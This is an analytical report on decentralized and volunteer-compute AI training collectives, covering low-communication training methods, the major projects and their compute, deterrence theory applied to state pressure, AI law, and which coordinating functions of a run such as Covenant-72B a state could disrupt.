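# Points of leverage over decentralized and volunteer-compute AI training collectives

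## What decentralized and volunteer AI training collectives are

An AI training collective is a group of separate parties who pool their computers over the internet to train one model. Some members donate machine time, as volunteers have long done for scientific projects, and others earn cryptocurrency tokens for it. In the best-known cases, a startup writes the software, picks the training data and runs some of the machines. The models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots. By March 2026, the largest had 72 billion parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The leading AI companies use far more computing power in their own data centers.

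Governments still have a reason to watch these groups. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on training happening in a few large data centers, which are easy to find. The research group Epoch AI concludes in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that decentralized projects limit how much such rules can cover. A state that wanted to stop or restrain a collective would need something else to act on, such as a server, a company, a token, or an identifiable contributor. Pooling computers to train a model is lawful on its face, and a state's ability to interfere does not settle whether it would be right to do so.

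### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training a language model is a loop. The chips predict each next fragment of text in a batch, measure the error and compute a gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. When many chips share the work, each computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, apply the same small change to every copy of the model, and start the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), the chips update one another several times a second.

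The averaging has to finish before the next step can start, so the slowest link limits everyone's speed. Data centers solve this with expensive cabling. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the startup Pluralis, machines need links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds. Internet links carry hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

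Breakdowns are the other problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company can recover from these because it owns spare machines and can restart from a saved copy. A network of home computers would spend most of its time restarting, because every few minutes an owner would switch one off without warning.

Epoch AI put numbers on the bandwidth problem. Its example is DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Suppose that at each update a machine must send and receive one 32-bit number per parameter over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

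$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

Eight days repeated 235,000 times is roughly 5,000 years. By the same calculation, the largest model that could synchronize in ten minutes on such a line would have about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek v3.

### Low-communication training

The solution is to exchange updates less often and make each one smaller. Most current methods descend from DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. One of these is SparseLoCo, which the startup Covenant AI used to train its 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of SparseLoCo as follows.

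1. Every peer (one contributor's machine or group of machines) starts from the same shared model, $\theta$.
2. Each peer $r$ trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data and ends up with its own version, $\theta_r$.
3. The peer subtracts the new weights from the old: $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$. This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It does the job of a gradient but covers many steps of training instead of one.
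4. The peer compresses the pseudo-gradient to $\widehat{\Delta}_r$ by keeping only the largest entries and rounding them to a few bits. It saves most of what it left out and adds that to its next pseudo-gradient, so that small but persistent changes get through eventually.
5. The peers exchange their compressed pseudo-gradients, average them and apply the result, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \widehat{\Delta}_r$, where $R$ is the number of peers and $\alpha$ a step size. All of them now hold the same new model, and the next round begins.

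The savings from less frequent exchanges and from compression multiply. DiLoCo ran up to 500 local steps per exchange with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold before any compression. SparseLoCo synchronizes more often but compresses more. It sends 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so 896 bits replace 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. With 30 local steps per round, traffic falls about 4,400-fold, and the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example become a little over one. The comparison is crude, since each peer also has to download every other peer's update and the download grows with the group, but a figure near one year makes this a practical engineering problem.

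Training separately and averaging later is not mathematically the same as ordinary training, and the results get worse as the number of peers grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one peer to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern held up to 10,000 peers, a collective would need about six times the compute of a data center for the same result, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight peers measured.

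In DiLoCo and similar methods, every peer holds the whole model. For a 72-billion-parameter model, that meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips per peer, which volunteers don't have at home. Pluralis therefore splits the model itself. Each contributor's machine holds one stage, a few consecutive layers, and the stages pass intermediate results along a chain. In an 8.6-billion-parameter model, a single passage of text produces about 671 megabits of these results at every boundary between stages, which take several seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Avraham and colleagues shrink them about a hundredfold by building the model so that the results always fit a much smaller set of coordinates. Machines that hold the same stage stay synchronized by averaging a small random share of their weights, for instance 5 percent, while training continues.

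Gaming-class graphics cards can then take part, and no single contributor ever holds the complete model. This makes a large difference to anyone trying to locate a collective's weights, because a DiLoCo-style run leaves a full copy with every peer.

A third kind of work, reinforcement learning, suits slow links even better. Developers use it to improve a model after its main training. Many machines generate attempts at problems, and a smaller group updates the model's weights from the scored results. The generating machines can tolerate slow links because they can work from a copy of the model that is several steps out of date. The startup Prime Intellect used over 800 nodes this way for its model INTELLECT-2. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a more experimental design, which gives each block of a model its own training goal so that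 workers need not pass errors back through the whole network. The paper's tests so far are small.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Writers on AI policy often use "decentralized training" for two different things. The Transformer article uses it for a company that splits one training run among several of its own data centers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue for distinguishing distributed from decentralized training. They define distributed training as training across physically distant sites with a central entity coordinating, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Decentralized training, as they define it, uses computers that a community provides and has no central coordinating entity. Their example is INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model.

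The two share most of their technology but pose very different problems for a government. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier model's compute, even across several locations. A regulator can keep a list of those companies, but not of the members of a volunteer collective, who change by the hour.

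No existing network fits the second definition literally, though. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had become fully decentralized by the time they wrote, although developers had declared it a goal. They note that a network can remain centralized if its models synchronize through a single server, or if an organization assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages the resources.

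A year later the gap was still there. Avraham and colleagues write that the mid-2026 Pluralis run "was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis nodes. Some researchers do not try to close the gap. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, built a system that pools the chips of several universities around one cloud server, because campus firewalls block incoming connections and make a simple peer-to-peer network unrealistic. They consider the main technical obstacles unsolved at the scale broad participation would require.

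Training is best called decentralized when many parties contribute the computers and the developers aim to do without a central coordinator, whether or not they have succeeded.

Runs also differ in who can join. A permissionless run accepts anyone who meets the technical requirements, while a whitelisted run accepts only contributors the organizers have approved. INTELLECT-1 was whitelisted. The Pluralis run was permissionless, but every machine had to join through one company server.

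Kryś and colleagues name several benefits of decentralization, though they take no position on whether it is good on balance. People and companies hold far more data than they publish, such as private conversations, car telemetry and camera footage. With suitable methods, a model could learn from this data without the owners handing it over. The data could also stay in its own country, which might make international projects easier. Cheap, collectively owned models would also make individuals and nations less dependent on a few providers. Luo and colleagues add that smaller institutions often have relevant private data and idle chips but can't train a large model alone.

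The privacy benefit is still mostly unrealized. Covenant AI and Pluralis both pretrained on public web text, as did the other large run of this type, Nous Research's Consilience, which added public code. The argument that decentralized training would weaken the largest companies' hold on AI is better supported, and it applies to both Covenant AI and Pluralis. Covenant AI released its weights under a license that lets anyone use them. Pluralis instead wants a model whose weights nobody can extract, so that its value stays with the people who trained it.

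### The projects and where their computers come from

The volunteer precedent is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, for use in drug research. At its peak it had around 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and it was the first pool of computers to pass $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations per second. It showed that very large numbers of people will lend their machines to strangers for free, but not that they could train a model that way. Protein simulations break up into pieces that machines can work on separately, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the raw figure to AI, where the workload is very different. Volunteer AI systems include Hivemind, Learning@home and Petals, which Toth and Oprisa credit with showing that mixed machines on the internet can train or run large models.

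Pluralis is the closest current successor. Its Pluralis-8B run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and drew 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. Contributors got a score and a place in a public ranking. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run kept going throughout, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a data-center baseline. The run was only partly a volunteer effort, because the company ran the first 5,000 steps entirely on its own machines. After that, it ran the first and last stages of the model only on its own machines and kept at least four of its own nodes in each stage between.

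Covenant AI paid its contributors instead. It trained its 72-billion-parameter model, published in March 2026, in a permissionless run on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people with tokens for AI-related computing. Lidin and colleagues call the run the largest of its type to date and count at least 70 peers that took part at some point.

Prime Intellect became known for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that up to 14 approved nodes trained together over the internet. The company has since moved toward compute it controls, and it trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project than INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026), written by its engineers in October 2026, discusses a coding agent with more than 300,000 downloads. That month, the company's website offered customers training, inference (running finished models) and compute.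 That is a cloud business, so anyone who wanted to pressure it would be dealing with an ordinary company.

Nous Research built Psyche, a network on which approved contributors trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues still described that effort as ongoing in March 2026. For its November 2026 release, Arete-27B, the company instead further trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reinforce what it calls Western values (Nous Research, *Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026). Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

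Gensyn, the last of the well-known groups, has so far stood out more for its funding than for any model. Kryś and colleagues put that funding at \$43 million, the second most among six startups that had raised about \$145 million in total. Nous Research had raised the most, at \$50 million. Epoch AI does not name any Gensyn model among the largest decentralized runs.

Collectives thus mix donated, token-paid and company-run computing, and the mix affects what leverage others have over them. A volunteer has little to lose if a run ends except the result, while a token-paid peer has an income and an investment in hardware. A company has staff, investors and a registered office.

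### How large the collectives are

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The figures here for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The INTELLECT-1 figure comes from Epoch AI, and the Pluralis figure is the company's own measurement.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could join |
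|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. If the gap kept shrinking by a factor of four each year, it would close in about five years (Epoch AI gives five and a half). Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade. It thinks the bandwidth problem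 can be solved, but doubts whether decentralized projects can gather enough chips.

In principle, the supply of idle chips does not limit these collectives. Epoch AI counted chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, with under 2 percent in the largest data center. To guess how many a collective could attract, it looked at two older networks. Folding@home's peak computing power, sustained for 100 days, would support a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar in scale to GPT-4's. Bitcoin miners have built equipment worth about \$30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would still have been frontier scale in late 2025.

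Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Mining machines can't train language models, so the Bitcoin figure measures only how much capital a token once attracted. The difference between the two ceilings suggests that motives matter, since the network that paid its members implies a training run about 150 times larger than the network that relied on goodwill does.

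One input, Epoch AI's estimate of Templar's computing power, looks doubtful. Epoch AI credits Templar, Covenant AI's network and the largest it found in operation, with 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report for the 72-billion-parameter run imply a figure nearer 7 × 10¹⁶, which would be about 4,000 times less than a frontier data center. Folding@home's peak would then be about 35 times Templar's computing power, which is consistent with the bottom of the 30-to-3,000 range.

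The runs published since then do not continue the trend. If the largest run had kept growing 20-fold a year, it would have used between 2 and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2026. Covenant-72B, already in training when Epoch AI wrote, used about a fifth of that, and Pluralis-8B about a hundredth. Two runs are weak evidence against five years of growth, and Pluralis chose its model size to test its system, not to set a record. But if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year and no larger collective run has appeared, the gap between frontier and collective runs has widened to several thousandfold. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published by the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen draw on interviews with 36 people who build or study such alternatives. They found working systems at almost every layer of the AI industry, but not in chip manufacturing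 or frontier-scale training.

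## What makes something a target: punishment, denial and disruption

A state that wants to stop an activity can frighten people away from it, persuade them that it will fail, or stop it by force. These effects last for different lengths of time. A training run that police shut down may resume within days, but police don't have to intervene if nobody thinks a run is worth starting.

### Punishment and denial

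Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening those considering it with a penalty greater than their gain, while deterrence by denial works by convincing them that the act will fail. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in a 1959 monograph and discussed how deterring an attack relates to defending against one in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

Snyder was writing about the Cold War. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Aihito Yamashita quotes a version in which denial means the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment means the threat of nuclear weapons. The general idea doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, credits Snyder with a broader distinction between imposing losses far greater than anything an aggressor could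 gain and preventing the attack itself from succeeding.

Punishment and denial both aim to change a decision. Snyder wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Disruption, which means stopping or slowing an activity by direct action, belongs with defense because it limits what people can do without necessarily making them less willing to do it. Mike Gallagher (2019), in *State of Deterrence by Denial*, explains that denial works by changing an attacker's own estimate of the chance of success, so a state with a secret way to break every training run would deter nobody until people learned of it.

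Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's monograph, describes a trade-off between punishment and denial. Punishment threatens great damage, but a state is less likely to carry it out, because a nuclear power hesitates to strike a country that can strike back. Denial threatens less damage but is much more likely to be carried out, and the other side can estimate its effect from public information. Volunteers who lend their computers can't strike back, so a state wouldn't have that reason to hesitate. Punishment could still be unlikely, because the state may not know who the volunteers are.

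Snyder conceded that the line between punishment and denial is not perfectly sharp. An army that holds a border to deny territory also punishes invaders by killing them, and a fine meant to punish a startup also ends its training run if it bankrupts the company.

### Force, threats and a seized server

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separates brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something, and it succeeds only when someone uses it. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve, because nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. Prison can serve either purpose, so success means many prisoners if the aim is to keep criminals off the street, but few if the aim is to deter crime.

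Coercion works only on people who have something to lose. Schelling remarks that a threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. It will not work against a smart contract either, which is a program on a blockchain that pays people by fixed rules. A state can threaten only the people who own, use or can change the program.

In a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from what he calls compellence, which makes someone act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Compellence needs a deadline because it demands action, and the pressure often has to begin before the other side responds. One of his examples is from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew.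 The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew.

Schelling notes that stopping something already under way partly resembles compellence. A state would often be in this position with a collective, since it may learn of a training run only after the run has started. It would also have little time to act. The Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days, less time than many court cases take, and no later agreement can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

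A hypothetical case shows how force can succeed while coercion fails. Suppose 200 volunteers in a dozen countries join a collective called Lantern to train a language model for 40 days. A three-person nonprofit runs the one server that admits machines and starts each round. Every volunteer's machine holds a recent copy of the model. On day 12, police with a court order seize the server from the data center where the nonprofit rents it.

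Training stops within the hour. The nonprofit rents another server in a different country, loads the latest copy of the model and sends out the new address. Lantern is running again by day 16. The police did what they set out to do, but they gave nobody a new reason to stay away. The volunteers have lost four days, nobody has fined them or threatened to, and they have seen the run survive a raid.

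Repeated raids could change that. If police raided every ten days and each raid set training back four days, Lantern would need about 67 days to do 40 days' work. If they raided every four days, it would never finish. Organizers who expected this would have no reason to begin, so disruption would then act as deterrence by denial.

### Two decisions a state can try to change

Contributors and organizers make separate decisions. A contributor joins when

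$$b > c + p \cdot L$$

- $b$ is the benefit of taking part, such as tokens, a place in a public ranking or the satisfaction of helping.
- $c$ is the ordinary cost, mostly electricity, hardware and time.
- $p$ is the chance of a penalty, as the contributor sees it.
- $L$ is the size of that penalty, for instance a fine or the loss of a machine.

Punishment works by raising $p \cdot L$ above the margin $b - c$. If a volunteer values taking part at \$50 and spends \$30 on electricity, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fine above \$20,000 would be enough to deter them. The formula uses only the average loss, so people who dread a small chance of ruin would drop out at a lower fine.

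Yamashita gives a related formula by Alexander George for a state considering an attack. In George's version, the attacker gains only if no retaliation comes. Contributors, by contrast, can usually keep their tokens or their satisfaction even if a penalty follows, so $b$ appears here at full value.

The organizers start a project when

$$q \cdot V > C$$

Here $q$ is the organizers' estimate of the chance of success, $V$ is the value of success to them, and $C$ is the cost of the run to them. Denial works by lowering $q$. Suppose a finished model would be worth \$10 million and the run costs \$2 million. The organizers will go ahead unless they put the chance of success below $C/V$, which is 20 percent. If the run cost them only \$500,000, the state would have to convince them that the chance was below 5 percent.

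Donated computers reduce the organizers' costs in this way, so volunteers make a project harder to deter by denial, even though a modest fine could scare them off. Denial also gets harder as a run proceeds. Halfway through the \$2 million run, the organizers have only \$1 million left to spend, so the state would have to bring their estimate below 10 percent to make them quit.

The two decisions affect each other, because $q$ falls when enough contributors leave. But frightening the contributors doesn't necessarily frighten the organizers. Schelling makes a similar point about the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs were meant to terrify Londoners, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to coerce him. A state that fines volunteers may coerce them while the organizers look for more volunteers.

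### Five tests for a point of leverage

A point of leverage is a person, asset or function that a state can reach and whose loss would hurt the collective or its members. Five tests follow from the two inequalities and Schelling's conditions for a working threat.

1. The state can find it. If nobody can identify a contributor, $p$ is zero, and the size of the penalty no longer matters.
2. It lies within reach of law or force. A developer whom everyone knows may still be safe in a country that refuses to help.
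3. Its loss hurts. For punishment, the loss has to outweigh what somebody gains by taking part. For denial, it has to damage the run's chances.
4. It is slow to replace. Otherwise the organizers' estimate of success soon recovers.
5. The state can lift the threat if the target complies. Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

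Not every strategy needs all five tests. Denial can work without the last one, since organizers who expect to fail have nothing to bargain over. Punishment can work even when the target is quickly replaced, because a fine on one volunteer may scare others after a newcomer has taken that volunteer's place. Disruption only requires the state to find and reach something the run depends on.

The table applies the tests to Lantern's server and to its lead developer, who publishes the code under a real name and lives in the country where the police acted.

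| Test | The server | The lead developer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state find it? | Yes, every machine needs its address | Yes |
| Is it within reach? | Yes, under a court order | Yes |
| Does its loss hurt? | It stops the run but costs nobody much | Yes, with a job, savings and liberty at stake |
| Is it slow to replace? | No, four days | Perhaps weeks, since two colleagues know the code |
| Can the state lift the threat? | It can return the server, but nobody needs it back | Only if it can say what the developer must stop doing |

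The server is therefore a good target for disruption but a poor one for deterrence. The developer looks like a target for punishment, provided they have done something unlawful. A state that threatened someone for writing and publishing ordinary research software would have trouble explaining what that person must do to comply, and it would probably lose in a country with independent courts.

### Threats of sabotage between states

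The best-known proposal for deterring AI projects relies on rival governments instead of courts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligence first and kept control of it might dominate every other state, perhaps by finding a way around their nuclear weapons. If it lost control, everyone would be at risk. In either case, rivals would have reason to stop the project, and they would have the means, from cyberattacks that degrade a training run to missile strikes on data centers. A government that expects such a response should be reluctant to try. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that the major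 powers are already in this position.

They support the claim about motives by noting that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. This precedent also counts against them, because it shows that a state with a strong motive for sabotage can still decide against it. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same kind of arrangement as one possible future. In it, sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains, or the threat of sabotage alone could lead governments to police themselves. The report describes the consequences of a violation only as "hopefully large enough" to prevent one.

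Despite its name, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which destroys cities after an attack, sabotage destroys the project before it produces any benefit, which lowers $q$ and wastes the money already spent. The proposal therefore depends heavily on reliable sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is relatively easy. That is plausible for a single large data center, which has a fixed address and needs a lot of power.

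They regard the politics as harder. Their measures for keeping MAIM stable include clearly communicated escalation ladders, transparency into data centers, and building AI infrastructure far from population centers. Their table of open problems classes preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" technical task, but defining escalation thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear criteria for success. They acknowledge the difficulty of getting rivals to agree on what counts as a destabilizing project, but don't solve it.

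### Why the argument weakens for a collective

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM to restrain superpowers, not volunteer projects. For "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), they recommend controls on chips, protection of model weights and safeguards against misuse. An open training collective fits neither category. A government might still try to apply the logic of sabotage to one, especially if collectives grew.

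The first obstacle would be finding someone who could comply. A head of government can order a national project to stop, but each contributor to a permissionless run can only withdraw their own machine, and a stranger may take their place. If a company coordinates the run, the state can direct its threat at that company. The closer developers get to their goal of having no central coordinator, the less able anyone is to accept the state's terms on the collective's behalf.

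Sabotage also loses much of its effect when machines are replaceable. The Pluralis-8B run continued as nodes joined and left, so destroying a few contributors' computers would have affected it much as ordinary departures did. But the run depended on particular nodes that the company operated, and it did not have the same resilience to losing those.

A threat of serious force would also be hard to believe. Schelling observes that "Many territories are just not worth a war," and the same applies to a model trained with far less computing power than the leading ones. The contributors' machines may also be in homes and universities in friendly countries, whose governments could treat an attack on the machines as an attack on their territory. If a collective did reach the frontier, rivals would have a much stronger motive to act, but they would still have to work out whom to threaten.

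The word "mutual" no longer fits either. Two powers each have a reason for restraint because the other can retaliate. Volunteers have no data centers that a state could threaten and no missiles to retaliate with. Only domestic law, or the governments of the countries where they live, could protect them from a state that had decided to act.

A permissionless training run is easier to detect than a secret national project because it has to advertise itself to attract contributors. A foreign intelligence service can learn of the run from its website, but identifying the people operating the machines is hard.

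Because anyone can join, a state could also enter under a false name and secretly degrade the model. Such sabotage might ruin a run, but it would deter future runs only if people understood why that one had failed. Organizers who blamed a software error would fix it and try again.

### Which act would be forbidden

A rival power can announce its own red line, but a state that acts through courts needs a law that prohibits the conduct. None of the main AI rules that Samar Ansari (2026) surveys in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes it an offense to pool computers to train a model.

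The EU's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models below that threshold have lighter duties. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the threshold amount. A collective could legally cross the threshold, but it would break the law if the responsible party failed to carry out the required duties. That party may be hard to identify in a run without a coordinator.

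In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above a certain size. It also covered cloud providers with computing clusters that exceeded $10^{20}$ operations per second and had links of 100 gigabits per second. Another executive order revoked it in January 2025. The cluster rule would not have applied to today's collectives, which fall far short of both thresholds. Britain relies on voluntary agreements, under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release.

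American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Someone who smuggled such chips and lent them to a collective would have broken the law whatever the chips were used to compute. Token sales and payments to people under sanctions raise separate questions of financial law. Such rules can give a state leverage over particular members, but only for offenses other than training.

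Thresholds also raise the problem of what to count. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one large run among several cloud providers so that no single part looks big enough to regulate. An honest collective produces the same pattern because it combines many small contributions into one model. Traffic between the parts may not reveal the run, since INTELLECT-1's machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes and developers could lengthen the gap. A legal threshold would therefore have to apply to the whole run, and someone would have to add up the parts. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for computing power and had no independent technical means of checking them.

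Proposals for international control would go further. Ansari describes one by Ramiah and colleagues that combines a registry of chips with licenses and limits on how many operations a chip may perform. Training without a license would then be clearly forbidden. The chips could also shut down at the limit, which would deny contributors computing power without anyone having to find them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years for enough of it to be in use.

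### The case against coercing lawful research

Until a legislature forbids some kind of training run, threatening participants means threatening to punish lawful conduct. This is unjust, and it also makes a poor threat, because, as Schelling argues, the target must know which behavior brings the penalty and which avoids it. If contributors can't tell where the line is, the cautious ones will leave any project that might cross it, including university projects that pool idle chips, and those already hiding will have less reason to change.

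A state can most easily find the people who work openly, publishing code under their own names, registering companies and answering questions from researchers. If it put pressure on them, the next group would learn to stay anonymous, which would make any later law harder to enforce.

Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. They write that government intervention may be unnecessary if these projects stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defenses. The added danger currently looks small because anyone can download capable open models from large companies, as Nous Research did for its latest release. Shutting down a collective would not remove those models, and it would deprive the public of an alternative to a handful of powerful companies.

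The strongest reply, which Kryś and colleagues also report, is that governments should keep the ability to shut down dangerous models, both during training and after release. A future network that was truly peer-to-peer might have no obvious point at which to intervene, and a state that waited for proof of danger could act too late. This is a reason to settle in advance which runs would be unlawful, who would be responsible for them and how a government could stop one. It is a much weaker reason to threaten the people behind today's runs, which are small and mostly public.

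## The coordinating functions that remain central in a decentralized run

When many machines train one model together, a coordinator has to settle what they are training, which text each machine works on and when they exchange results. The coordinator is rarely a single organization or system. In the Covenant-72B run, Covenant AI, the Bittensor blockchain, a cloud storage company and a scoring program each did part of the job. A state that wanted to interrupt such a run would need to know which part the members could least do without and how fast they could replace it.

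### What a coordinator does

The job breaks down into eight functions. A checkpoint, in the last row, is a saved copy of the model from which training can resume.

| Function | What stops without it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the run (model, data, settings) | Nobody can adjust the run or plan the next one, though the current round continues | Another team that has the code and knows how to use it |
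| Admitting peers | Newcomers can't join | A second admission server, or an open list |
| Helping peers find one another | Newcomers and peers with changed addresses lose contact | Any current member who shares a list of addresses |
| Assigning data | Peers duplicate one another's work or run out of text | A shared random number and copies of a public dataset |
| Keeping the clock | Peers finish at different times and average mismatched updates | An internet time service and an agreed timetable |
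| Scoring updates | Peers can't tell useful updates from useless ones, and pay stops | Another validator, or a closed group whose members trust each other |
| Combining updates | The peers' models drift apart | Any machine that can fetch the updates |
| Storing checkpoints | Newcomers and crashed machines have nothing to start from | A copy from any up-to-date peer |

A run that loses its way of combining updates stops making shared progress within one round. Closing an admission server works more slowly, because it only keeps newcomers out. In the Pluralis-8B run, about 15 nodes left each day, and about 60 remained at the end. If the company's admission server had closed then and nodes had kept leaving at the same rate, those 60 would have been gone in about four days.

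Most of these functions need little hardware, and a competent volunteer could set up a substitute for several of them in an afternoon. The operator can still remain central, because getting members to agree on a substitute is harder than setting one up. Suppose an admission server disappears and two members each set up a new one, starting from different checkpoints. If half the peers join each server, the collective ends up training two models, each at half the speed. A recognized operator prevents this by announcing a single address that everyone trusts.

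### One round of Covenant-72B

A round of Covenant-72B lasted a little over 21 minutes. It had four stages, and different parties could have interrupted each of them.

For the first 20 minutes, every peer took 30 training steps on its own chips and exchanged nothing with the others. Covenant AI had already converted the training text into tokens and put it in cloud storage, and peers downloaded their portions ahead of time, so an outage at the data host would have taken a while to affect training. To interrupt the training itself, someone would have had to reach a peer's machines, power supply or data center, and would have stopped only that peer.

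Each peer then compressed its pseudo-gradient and uploaded it to its own storage account, or bucket, on R2, a service of the American company Cloudflare. Cloudflare could have removed one peer by closing its bucket, or stopped the whole exchange by closing all of them. The buckets would not have been hard to find, because peers publish the keys for reading them on the blockchain, where a government can look them up as easily as another peer can.

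This arrangement comes from an earlier run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) explains that cloud storage spares peers from configuring firewalls and gives every upload a reliable time stamp, but concedes that all communication then depends on the provider. Peers could move to another provider, since many companies offer storage in the same format. They would need new accounts, new keys on the blockchain and an agreement about where to go, which would probably take days rather than weeks.

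In the third stage, a validator, meaning a participant who runs Covenant AI's scoring system, Gauntlet, chose which updates to use. The validator made quick checks on all the submissions, tested a sample to see whether they improved the model, and broadcast a list of the peers whose updates everyone should use. The validator could have left out a particular peer or published no list at all.

Bittensor allows several validators and combines their scores to set pay. But in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake (tokens it puts at risk as a guarantee of good conduct) supplied both the list of chosen peers and the location of the checkpoints. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that later versions could decentralize. If that validator were removed, the one with the next-largest stake would presumably replace it, but it could take over quickly only if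 it was already running the same software and had an up-to-date copy of the model.

Finally, the peers downloaded the chosen updates from one another's buckets and averaged them. Cloudflare could also have interrupted this stage. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took about 70 seconds a round, leaving the chips training 94.5 percent of the time.

The stated connection speeds don't fit that figure. With the compression settings used, one update is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 updates would take ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second, but about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so the limits were probably in bytes. If so, the peers had data-center connections as well as data-center chips, and few of them could have moved their machines into a house to avoid attention.

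The Bittensor blockchain served all four stages. It held the register of peers and the keys to their buckets, it determined pay, and its clock set the short window in which uploads counted. If it had halted, peers who already had the keys could still have read one another's buckets, but they would have needed another clock and would have stopped earning.

### How many peers there were, and who steered them

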